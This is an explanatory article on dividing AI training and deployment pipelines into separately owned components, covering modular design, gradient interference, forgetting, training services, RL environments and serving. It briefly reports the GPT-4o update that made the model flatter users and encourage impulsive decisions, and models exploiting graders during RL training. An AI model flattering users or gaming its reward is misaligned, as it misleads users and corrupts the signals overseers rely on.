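# Dividing large AI training and deployment systems into separately owned components

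## What does it mean to divide an AI system into separately owned components?

Dividing an AI system into separately owned components means arranging the work so that each part has a team that can change it and is responsible for it. Where possible, the same is done with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that jointly determine its output. Programmers have divided ordinary software this way since at least the early 1970s, and much of an AI system is ordinary software. Most of the difficulty lies in the trained model, which is not. A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, is built in stages, usually by different people, but all their work ends up in one set of weights. Nothing in the weights shows which team's work produced which numbers.

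### How a language model is made

The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and saved weights from every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete view of the sequence.

Data collection comes first. Engineers gather raw documents such as web pages, books and code, decide which sources to favour, clean the text and delete duplicates, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. They pass on plain text, with the sources mixed in chosen proportions. A tokeniser then converts the text into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words, and later converts the model's output back into text. Developers often reuse an existing tokeniser. Olmo 3's is derived from one made by OpenAI, and Liu, Ranjan and colleagues took theirs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026).

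In pretraining, the trainers start from random weights and adjust them over trillions of tokens so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. They then hand on a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. Pretraining took about 45 of the roughly 56 days of training for the larger Olmo 3 model. Mid-training continues from that checkpoint on a smaller, richer set of maths, code and worked reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its typical size as 100 to 500 billion tokens and describes its purpose as preparing the model for reinforcement learning rather than teaching it new facts.

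Post-training shapes the model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate a collection of example conversations, producing a model that answers questions instead of only continuing text. Many developers, including the Olmo team, then tune the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning takes the tuned model, a set of prompts and a source of reward. The model writes answers, the reward signals score them, and the trainers update the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities its reward signals are meant to capture, and says that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour.

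Evaluation takes a checkpoint and produces scores that someone uses to decide whether to release the model or train it further. Developers run it throughout the process, though most diagrams place it late.

Serving takes the finished weights and a user's request and returns text at tolerable speed and cost. Engineers store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) and often add a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead for the large model to check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model of 501.3 billion weights paired with a draft model of 1.93 billion. The harness is the software around the served model. It takes the user's input, assembles the model's prompt, provides tools and memory, and carries out the model's tool calls.

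Safety filters are separate programs, usually small classifiers, that read the request or the reply and pass, block or flag it. Safety training instead changes the model's weights. Reflection trained Beam to turn down harmful requests, and reports that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of them and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A developer who wants to keep a model from helping with some task can therefore train it to refuse, add a filter, or do both.

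The stage boundaries are partly convention. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses one training formulation for both collected and model-generated data, so developers can vary their order and mixture without a separate algorithm for each stage.

### Component, owner, interface, separable data

A component is a part of a training or deployment system that someone can change or replace on its own. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an eight-stage post-training recipe, uses two outside packages, Megatron-LM for training and SGLang for generating text. Because both packages change quickly, *Rufus-Air* fixes each at one exact version and adds a small set of patches, so that an outside update cannot alter a run halfway through.

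An owner is the team or organisation that decides on changes to a component and is responsible for its failures. Published credits list contributors, who may not be owners. For example, the appendix to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) names four people for evaluation methods and infrastructure, and five more for technical leadership and work across the workstreams. It does not show who could have refused a change or who has to repair a component when it breaks.

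An interface is what other components may rely on about a component: its inputs, its outputs and its promised behaviour. In a training pipeline, inputs and outputs are easier to define than promised behaviour. Liu and colleagues released six checkpoints, one for each major stage, and anyone can load one and continue training from it. A mid-training team's main promise to the next team is that the model will learn well from post-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a case in which this promise failed: the same reinforcement-learning recipe produced strong gains on a Qwen model and none on a Llama model, whose mid-training had lacked dense reasoning data. The mid-training team can't simply measure its checkpoint before handing it over to check that the promise holds. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that measures of the base model that took little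 compute did not reliably predict results after post-training, so its developers had to run the next team's stage, putting each candidate through an identical round of fine-tuning to compare them.

Data is separable if someone can trace its effect on the system to one component and remove that effect by removing the component. The Olmo team tested SwallowMath, a set of rewritten web pages, in a short trial run and saw a gain of 16.0 points on the MATH benchmark. But Llama models had generated the text, and it carried licence restrictions, so the team rewrote the same source pages with a different model and called the result CraneMath. It produced a gain of 18.5 points, though with more tokens, so the two gains are not directly comparable. The swap was easy because the final model had not yet trained on either dataset. If the licence problem had surfaced after training, deleting the dataset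 would not have changed the model's weights.

With those terms in hand, a division is real if it passes three tests:

1. One owner can change the part without another team having to do work or give permission.
2. That owner can trace the part's data and remove it, along with its effects.
3. The other parts keep working when the part changes.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness sends with every request, does fairly well on these tests. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, to shorten answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time, saw a 3% drop on one evaluation, and reverted the change on April 20. No one retrained the model, and customers who used it directly through Anthropic's API noticed no change. But the prompt did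 poorly on the third test, because a line about length had lowered the quality of the code. A mid-training dataset does much worse. It usually passes the first test, fails the second as soon as training ends, and can fail the third in ways that show up only two stages later.

### Parnas and the keyword index

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, observed that textbooks praised modular programs but usually gave no rule for choosing the modules. He treated a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", which is close to what "component with an owner" means here.

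His example is a program that makes a keyword index. It reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. From "cats chase mice" it also makes "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

Parnas divided this program in two ways. The division by steps follows the order of processing: input, circular shift, alphabetising and output, with a master control module to run them in turn. Each step works on tables that earlier steps left in memory, so every step's programmers must know how those tables are laid out. The division by decisions adds a line storage module, and only its programmer knows how characters are stored in memory. Other modules call a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word of line ten. The circular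 shifter offers the same kind of function for rotated lines, and the alphabetiser offers one that returns, for example, the fortieth rotation in alphabetical order.

Parnas then listed five design decisions that a programmer might well want to revise, and asked which modules each revision would touch.

| Decision that changes | Modules to edit in the division by steps | Modules to edit in the division by decisions |
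|---|---|---|
| The input format | Input | Input |
| Holding all lines in memory at once | All of them | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one machine word | All of them | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of rotations instead of storing them in full | Circular shift, alphabetising, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting everything once, before output begins | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetiser |

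Parnas called the better criterion information hiding. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and assigns each to a single module, whose interface reveals as little about that decision as possible. Groups can also start work sooner because they need to agree only on function names and parameters, whereas dividing the system by steps requires them to design the shared tables together. Parnas broke his own rule in his circular shifter and classed the mistake as a design error. The interface specified a particular order for the rotations, which no other module needed, and this ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

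He concluded that it is almost always wrong to begin dividing a system from a flowchart. The sequence from data collection to safety filters is a flowchart, and labs that staff it stage by stage get a system divided the same way, as Conway's law (systems come to mirror the communication structure of the organisations that build them) would predict. But the decisions an AI developer is likely to revise, such as how warm the tone should be, what to refuse and how much virology the model should know, don't correspond to these stages. Refusals alone depend on the fine-tuning examples, the rewards, the system prompt and the filters, so revising them can mean changing several components, much like changing the memory layout in the division by steps.

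Parnas pointed out that both divisions could produce the identical running program. The separation exists in the versions that people read and edit, while the machine's copy "need only be used for running". The analogy is limited because the next team to work on a language model edits the same weights that run. The closest thing to source code is the training data and scripts. The Olmo team needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors to turn those into a finished model, which would cost $2.75 million at the rental price they assumed.

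### Boundaries around the model and boundaries inside it

This leaves two kinds of places to divide the system. Boundaries around the model separate programs and teams. They set apart the dataset before anyone trains on it, the task settings for reinforcement learning, the serving software, the harness, and the filters. Parnas's criterion applies to these boundaries more or less directly, and developers already use many of them.

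Dividing a model's weights would mean assigning some of them to one domain or one contributor. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so the weights become entangled, and a change to one part of the model alters how the others behave. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* outlines an alternative in which contributors train expert models separately and a routing mechanism, learned afterwards, picks the relevant ones for each query. If one expert turned out to have learned from personal or copyrighted data, the developer could remove or retrain it and leave the rest alone. A hospital could contribute an expert without handing over its records. *Toward modular models* presents these as possible benefits that need substantial further work. The same researchers' survey of 29 such methods found that some require contributors to share training data, so a hospital using those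 methods would still have to hand over its records.

Drawing an ownership boundary around a model is easy, but it doesn't divide what the model has learned. A boundary inside the weights might, if training can keep what each part learns separate.

### Owners for every stage, none for a behaviour

Assigning an owner to each stage can still leave a gap, as a trivial habit in OpenAI's models shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. The source was a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that did not.

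The trainers applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also describes a loop in which answers from reinforcement learning become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many references to goblins, as well as to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. To address the problem in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added a line to the prompt.

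OpenAI names no teams, so this account of ownership is inference. If each part had a competent owner, the owner of the personality reward would have wanted playful answers and got them. The owner of the fine-tuning data would have received examples that had scored well, and the owner of the Codex prompt would have received finished weights. No drop in an evaluation score revealed the cause. The habit was discovered because users complained of an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher, who had come across a few goblins, asked colleagues to include them in their check. An owner of the behaviour itself would have needed authority over the reward, the dataset and the prompt, as well as a reason to count goblins.

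## Why does changing one part of a trained system affect the others?

Changing one part of a model's weights alters how the other parts behave. This entanglement also arises between separate models when one takes another's output as its input. In both cases, a team can improve its own part by its own measure and leave another team worse off.

### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because the boundaries between components don't stop a change in one from affecting others. Developers use machine learning when they can't write the behaviour they want as ordinary program logic, so they can't promise precise behaviour to the owners of neighbouring components.

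The CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", describes how changing one part of a trained system affects the others. For example, a model might predict house prices from floor area, number of rooms and postcode. Larger houses tend to have more rooms, so the model learns to rely partly on each. If someone starts measuring area differently, retraining will also change how much the model relies on the number of rooms. The principle also applies to changes in data selection, sampling methods and learning settings.

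A correction cascade starts when a team needs a slightly different version of an existing model and trains a small second model to adjust its output. Suppose a delivery model predicts 30 minutes for rural trips that take 40, and a rural team adds a correction of 10. If the owner of the original model then improves its rural prediction to 38, the corrected prediction goes from 40, which was right, to 48. Retraining the correction would fix this, but other teams may have built further corrections on top of it. Sculley and colleagues call the end state an improvement deadlock, in which making any single model more accurate makes the system worse. They suggest training the original model to distinguish the cases, or building a separate model.

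Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. For instance, one team might log its model's predictions, and another might start reading the log because it is convenient. The owner then can't warn the second team before changing the model. Access controls help because they require each consumer to ask for access. Changes can also cause problems for consumers the owner does know about. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* points to updates of cloud image-recognition services that cause errors in the programs calling them.

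Separate ownership makes some of these effects worse. If one team owns a badly calibrated signal and another trains a model on it, the model learns to compensate for the error. When the first team fixes the signal without telling the second, the second team's model breaks. Keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until the second team has checked the new one prevents this, but someone has to maintain both versions, and the frozen one becomes outdated.

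### When a better model makes the system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the downstream models doesn't always fix these problems. They call an upstream improvement self-defeating if the new model beats the old one on its own fixed test, but at least one downstream model does worse than before, even after every downstream model is retrained on the new outputs.

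They split a downstream model's avoidable error into parts, any of which can grow when the upstream model improves.

| Source of error | How an upstream improvement can increase it |
|---|---|
| Upstream error | The new output has lost information the downstream model needs. A model that separates cats from dogs better by making all dogs look alike is less useful to a classifier of dog breeds. |
| Upstream compatibility error (a part of upstream error, when several models feed one) | Two upstream models made mistakes that the downstream model could play off against each other, and fixing one model destroys the pattern. |
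| Downstream approximation error | The new output calls for a more complex downstream model than its owner uses, such as a curved boundary where the model can draw only straight lines. |
| Downstream estimation error | The downstream model could use the new output, but its owner has too few examples to train it to do so. |

The experiment used a vision system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the images. Nearby points shift a lot and distant points very little. Software turns the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate models detect cars and pedestrians in it.

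The researchers replaced the original disparity model, which had been trained to minimise errors in depth, with one trained to minimise errors in disparity. The test also measured disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21. But after they retrained the detectors, average precision for cars, a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. For pedestrians, it fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with one type of detector. With another type, it barely changed in the three-dimensional test but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 in a test that used a view from above.

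The two losses probably had different causes. The new disparity model was better at close range and worse at long range, and most cars are far away, so the car detector received worse information where it mattered. Pedestrian detection got worse even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. The likely cause is that the detector had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant ones had become noisier. When training used only nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised the first detector's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and the second's from 44.10 to 46.14. The first detector still scored slightly below the 34.42 it had reached in the original system.

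This is a single case study on one dataset, and the drop in car detection is small, but it shows why an owner's own test does little to protect the owners of other components. The disparity team had improved its model by the agreed measure, and only the pedestrian team could have discovered that its detector now needed different training examples. Better disparity estimates weren't bad for the detectors in general. The car detector scored 68.06 with the true disparities as input. Wu and colleagues suggest a stricter interface that constrains the statistical form of a model's outputs, so that an update changes less of what downstream models receive.

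### What one training step does to another task

Tasks within a single model share the same weights, so no output passes between them that anyone could freeze or constrain. A short calculation gives how training on one task affects another.

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights, and let L_A and L_B be its losses on tasks A and B, where lower is better. The gradient g_A lists, for each weight, how fast L_A rises as that weight increases. A training step for task A moves the weights a short distance against this gradient:

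θ′ = θ − η g_A

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. For a small enough step, the change in task B's loss is roughly B's own gradient multiplied by the movement of each weight, added up over all weights:

L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ g_B · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls a positive inner product "transfer", because training on A also improves B, and a negative one "interference". The relation is symmetrical, so if a step for A harms B, a step for B from the same point also harms A.

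In a model with only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and g_A = (3, 1), the step lowers the first weight by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. A's loss falls by about 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10.

- **B gains.** If g_B = (2, −1), the inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, and B's loss falls by about 0.05. The second weight moved the wrong way for B, but the first more than made up for it.
- **B loses.** If g_B = (−3, 2), the inner product is −9 + 2 = −7, and B's loss rises by about 0.07.

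Team A sees its loss fall by 0.10 in either case. Its calculation doesn't involve g_B, so it can't tell the cases apart without measuring task B.

If task B made no use of the weights that A's training changes, the inner product would be zero, and training on A would neither harm nor help B. Riemer and colleagues point out that sharing fewer weights reduces the potential for both transfer and interference. In the example, separate weights would prevent B's loss of 0.07 in one case and its gain of 0.05 in the other. Any division of a model's weights between owners involves this tradeoff.

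### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose one team trains a model on its domain and hands it to a second team, which trains it only on its own examples. Training steps that conflict with the first domain raise the model's loss on that domain, and later steps don't correct this because the training data no longer includes the first team's examples. Over thousands of steps, the model can lose much of what it learned from the first team. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which Riemer and colleagues credit to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989.

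The standard remedy is to train on both domains together. In the losing case above, the combined gradient is (3, 1) + (−3, 2) = (0, 3). A step against it lowers A's loss by 0.03 and B's by 0.06, so both improve, though A improves less than a third as much as it would have alone. But the two teams must now put their data into one run and agree on the mixture, and their influence can still be very unequal. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found an arithmetic task whose gradients were up to about 5.7 times as long as those of other tasks, as if its owner had chosen a learning rate that much higher.

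A more targeted approach removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient before adding the gradients together. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) does this separately for each module of the network, because the conflict between chat and maths training varied a lot from module to module. This approach too needs both tasks' gradients at the same time, so it reduces interference but doesn't let the teams work independently.

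How much a model forgets depends on the training method. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths, science, logic and code. When they fine-tuned it on one domain after another, its accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31.0% to 9.0%. Fine-tuning on science alone cut it to 10.0%. Fine-tuning on all four domains together instead raised it to 34.0%, and reinforcement learning on one domain after another raised it to 43.0%.

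Fine-tuning moved the weights more than two hundred times as far as reinforcement learning did. The updates for different tasks also differed in cosine similarity, which is their inner product with their lengths divided out. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means opposing directions. The similarity was around 0.1 or more in size for fine-tuning, with negative values for some pairs such as maths and code, and around 0.00001 for reinforcement learning.

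Part of their explanation is how their reinforcement-learning algorithm scores answers. It generates several answers to each prompt and weights each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. These weights add up to zero, so any part of the update that all the answers share cancels out, leaving only what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Fine-tuning has no such cancellation, and it trains the model towards answers it might never have written itself. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning taught a 3-billion-parameter model scientific question-answering faster than reinforcement learning did, but disrupted more of the model's existing internal circuits.

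### Harm without conflicting gradients

Reinforcement learning on one task can lower a model's score on another, so labs may not be able to avoid most coordination by having teams take turns with the model. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-weight model on code, then maths, then question answering, then creative writing. The maths score reached 66.49 after the maths stage, fell to 59.90 after question answering and ended at 57.66. Yet in a joint training run, the cosine similarity between the gradients for maths and question answering stayed near zero, so this measure showed little conflict between the two tasks.

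The inner-product formula misses this because it is only a first-order approximation. Ding and colleagues write the exact change in loss as that term plus a second term that depends on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends along the direction of movement. Once training on maths has settled, the maths gradient is close to zero, and so is its inner product with anything. But the model can still be at the bottom of a narrow valley. If the loss along one weight is 50x², its gradient at x = 0 is zero, but moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5.

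Maths and question answering mostly changed different neurons, with an overlap below 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the neurons most active on the two tasks overlapped by 0.515, more than for any other pair of tasks. So two teams assigned their own regions of an ordinary model can still interfere with each other, because one team's task uses neurons the other has edited.

A short extra round of maths training repaired the damage, bringing the score back to 66.04 with small changes elsewhere. Undoing the question-answering stage's edits in a selected 9.8% of the network's units recovered 57.4% of the maths points lost in that stage and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points. These results come from single training runs, so the small differences mean little, but the fall of almost nine points is less likely to be due to chance.

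The damage to maths is easy to miss in the model's average across all four domains, which fell only from 64.79 after the maths stage to 64.25 at the end because gains in writing and question answering offset most of the loss. Once someone noticed, the maths owner would need to train the model again, and the other owners would then have to recheck their own domains. Averaging weights isn't a reliable shortcut, since separately trained specialist models can interfere with each other when merged. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging did not fix forgetting even in a simple case with two networks.

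### Changes that pass alone and fail together

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into an update. This one included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

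One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish how much weight each signal had, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the candid answer 1 point ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 1 point ahead, so training starts to make flattery more likely.

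Testing changes one at a time can't reveal a fault that appears only when they are combined, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Seven changes make 127 combinations, counting each change alone. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a batch of seven changes to a self-revising system that detects faked medical images. Each change was safe individually, but admitting all seven together reversed the balance between the system's errors on real images and its errors on fakes. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds of revision did not restore the earlier balance.

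Probably no one at OpenAI could have seen the fault from inside a single component, though this is inference, since OpenAI doesn't describe its teams. The owner of the ratings reward had a signal that was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The owner of the primary reward might have changed nothing and still lost influence. The evaluators had good scores but no launch check for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers talked to the combined model, where the fault was, and said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update despite their doubts.

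OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and had noticed a problem by April 27. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. This removed the whole update, including any improvements, because the changes shared one set of weights and nobody could remove the ratings reward's effect alone. The update had also changed the default personality for everyone, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, which gives someone the authority to stop a release over a fault that belongs to no single component.

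### A reward that spread beyond its prompt

The goblin habit had a more local origin. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. One could reasonably conclude from those figures that the problem was confined to one optional feature.

The model's use of "goblin" wasn't confined to the Nerdy prompt, because the prompt limited when the trainers gave the reward, not which weights the reward changed. If a training step that makes "goblin" likelier after the Nerdy prompt also makes it likelier after other prompts, the inner product of the gradients for those two effects is positive. This is transfer, the same process that lets a model trained on one set of maths problems solve others. Training doesn't distinguish transfer the developer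 wants, such as better maths, from transfer the developer doesn't want, such as using "goblin" after other prompts.

Unlike the sycophancy, part of this fault could be detected by examining one component. The owner of the personality reward could have compared its scores for answers with and without creature words, as OpenAI eventually did, and found the bias before training. But that owner would have had to suspect those words. Seeing whether they had spread would also have meant testing the model without the Nerdy prompt, which was outside the feature. The owner of the fine-tuning data could have found the goblins with a word search, but the search would not have revealed the reward that produced them. The line OpenAI added to the Codex prompt is the kind of correction Sculley and colleagues warn about, because it depends on a flaw in the underlying model and someone has to remember to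 reconsider it once the flaw is gone.

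## Where do training and deployment pipelines already have boundaries?

Most existing boundaries separate programs, so an engineer can replace the program on one side without retraining a model. The interfaces mainly specify formats, such as which fields a request must have, and guarantee much less about quality. The table follows the order of the pipeline.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the interface fixes | What it fails to promise |
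|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser and chat template | Text and tokens | The vocabulary and the layout of a conversation | That text converted back into tokens will split in the same places |
| Checkpoint | Weights, sometimes with records that training needs to resume | The file format | That the model will learn well from further training |
| Training service | Examples, a loss function, generated text | A few calls for training and generating | Access to the model's inner layers |
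| RL environment | Tasks, the model's actions, rewards | How to start a task and take a step | That the reward is right |
| Inference engine (the program that runs the finished weights) | A prompt and a reply | The format of requests | Equally good answers from every server |
| System prompt | Instructions in ordinary language | Where the text goes | What effect a line will have |
| Harness | Conversation history, settings, tool results | The format of requests to the model | That the model sees everything it needs |
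| Tools connected by the Model Context Protocol | Descriptions, calls, results | Names, arguments and result formats | That a tool does what its description claims |
| Safety classifier | A request or reply, and a verdict | Pass, block or flag | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text |

### Text and tokens

A tokeniser usually comes with a chat template, a rule for laying out a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A model is trained on one such layout. If a developer serves it with a different template, the software still runs, but the prompts no longer match the format used in training. A model is also tied to its tokeniser because its first and last layers hold weights for every token in the vocabulary.

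Converting tokens to text and back can change them. A model might generate "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the tokeniser encodes the same text as one. If the training software stores the reply as text and encodes it again, the model trains on a token it didn't generate, whose probability may have been very different from that of the original tokens. Tasks with many turns make this worse, since the text of each turn goes into the next prompt. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for reinforcement learning, rewrote this part of its verifiers library in November 2025 so that the tokens themselves pass from turn to turn.

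### Tinker and other training services

Older training platforms often hid their components behind a single entry point. Facebook AI (2020) wrote that its own platforms took in a configuration file and returned a trained model. Researchers kept adding options until some of these files were longer than the code they were meant to replace. Each platform also had its own configuration system, so reusing a component from another platform was practically impossible. Facebook decided to use shared libraries for the training loop and the configuration system.

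Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines, separates the training algorithm from the cluster of processors that runs it. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the user writes the training loop as a short program on an ordinary computer and supplies the data or environment and the loss function. The service distributes the computation across many processors and handles hardware failures. The user can switch between supported models, which range from 1 billion to over 1 trillion weights, by changing one string in the program.

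Four calls do most of the work:

- `forward_backward` takes examples and a loss function, runs the model on the examples, and computes the gradient.
- `optim_step` uses the accumulated gradient to update the weights. This is the training step θ′ = θ − η g with refinements, such as adjusting the size of each weight's movement to its recent gradients.
- `sample` generates text from the model.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint.

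Supervised fine-tuning repeats the first two calls. For reinforcement learning, the user's program calls `sample` to get several answers, scores them with its own code, passes them to `forward_backward` with a loss that favours the better ones, and then calls `optim_step`. The user can switch between these methods or invent another without any work by Thinking Machines, which is more freedom than most training boundaries give one side.

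Tinker limits training to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Thinking Machines believes this performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page, a user's custom loss function receives the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens, so it can penalise an unlikely answer but not a pattern of activity in a middle layer.

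Even a well-documented interface can be misused without causing an error, and the same page contains two examples. One call for loading a checkpoint restores the weights but not the optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each step. Training then resumes from the same weights but updates them differently. A separate call restores both. Tinker's optimiser is the same as the standard one in the PyTorch library, except that weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, is off by default. Someone who copies a PyTorch script and leaves weight decay at its default gets a slightly different training run.

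Keeping the text generator up to date is harder. A user can request a fixed snapshot of the weights or an "inflight" version, which picks up new weights while training continues. Until an update reaches every server, an older inflight client may still get answers from the previous weights. A team using the inflight version therefore needs an algorithm that tolerates slightly outdated answers.

Other providers have adopted similar calls. Baseten offers `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `sample`, and AgentScope has its own version. Together AI's *API Reference* lists the same two training operations and includes full-weight training as well as LoRA. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* connects Tinker's own client software to a different server. A standard seems to be forming by imitation, which should make it easier for users to change provider.

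The user gives up control of the hardware in return. When the training tool retrain runs on Tinker, it ignores the user's choice of inference engine, attention kernel and devices, because the service sets them.

### Environments in a common package

An RL environment for coding typically contains a copy of a software project, a description of a bug and some hidden tests. Different groups have published many collections of these environments, each with its own way of running the model and grading the result, so a team that wanted to train on several collections had to write separate code to connect to each.

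OpenEnv is a common interface for such environments. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* introduced a first draft, in which a program calls `reset()` to start a task, `step()` to take an action and `close()` to finish. By June 2026 the main calls were `reset()`, `step()` and `state()` (Hugging Face, *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*, 2026). Each environment runs as a separate server inside a Docker container, which packages it with the software it depends on. So a training program that can make these three calls can use any OpenEnv environment.

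A committee that began with nine organisations, including Meta-PyTorch, Nvidia and Prime Intellect, now coordinates the project. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* later also lists Microsoft and RadixArk. The committee left rewards and training loops out of the standard so that specialist libraries can define them. This keeps the interface small, but an environment can therefore conform to OpenEnv and still have a bad grader.

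Prime Intellect's verifiers library instead divides an environment into the taskset (the tasks and their scoring), the harness the model runs in, and the runtime, which supplies an isolated machine. Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* describes a public collection of tasksets that users can install. In July 2026, *Scaling Agentic RL* reported that the company had put 23 existing tasksets behind one interface. They include about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 tasks in a command-line terminal and 137,600 search tasks. The library is still changing, and Brown (2026) labels it beta in *verifiers 0.4.1*.

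This separation leaves the search tool undefined for most of the search tasks, which contain only questions and scoring and rely on the harness for search. The owner of the harness can therefore make these tasks easier by installing a better search engine, so two teams' scores on the same taskset may not be comparable. One taskset, BrowseComp-Plus, avoids this problem by including its own search tool over a fixed set of 100,195 documents.

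A common interface also doesn't guarantee that the tasks are sound. Prime Intellect checked whether each software task's tests passed with the known correct fix applied and failed with no edits. Only 2,232 of the 4,703 tasks in Multi-SWE, a collection covering several programming languages, passed this screening, compared with 17,202 of 20,181 in Scale-SWE and 4,522 of 4,578 in R2E-Gym. The causes of failure included broken software packages, tests that needed a network connection, and tasks that gave full marks for doing nothing. A trainer could have loaded many of the rejected tasks through the same interface and received rewards from them.

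Grading can fail even on tasks that pass both checks. In most of these collections, the model works in the same isolated machine that later runs the grader. R2E-Gym's original package left the tests where the model could read them. Prime Intellect hides grading files until scoring, but says this reduces the risk without guaranteeing against it. It has seen models exploit graders in its own training runs, and plans to move grading to a separate machine.

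The opposite error is harder to catch. A test may require the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function, so a correct fix written differently gets no reward. Neither check reveals this, because the known fix passes the tests that came with it. The training team has to judge the reward as well as the connection, whether the environment comes from inside or outside the lab.

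### The inference engine

The same weights can give worse answers on one serving system than on another, though people who use an inference engine tend to assume otherwise. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how the company missed that aim in August and September 2025. The faults were all in the serving system, so a team that examined only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

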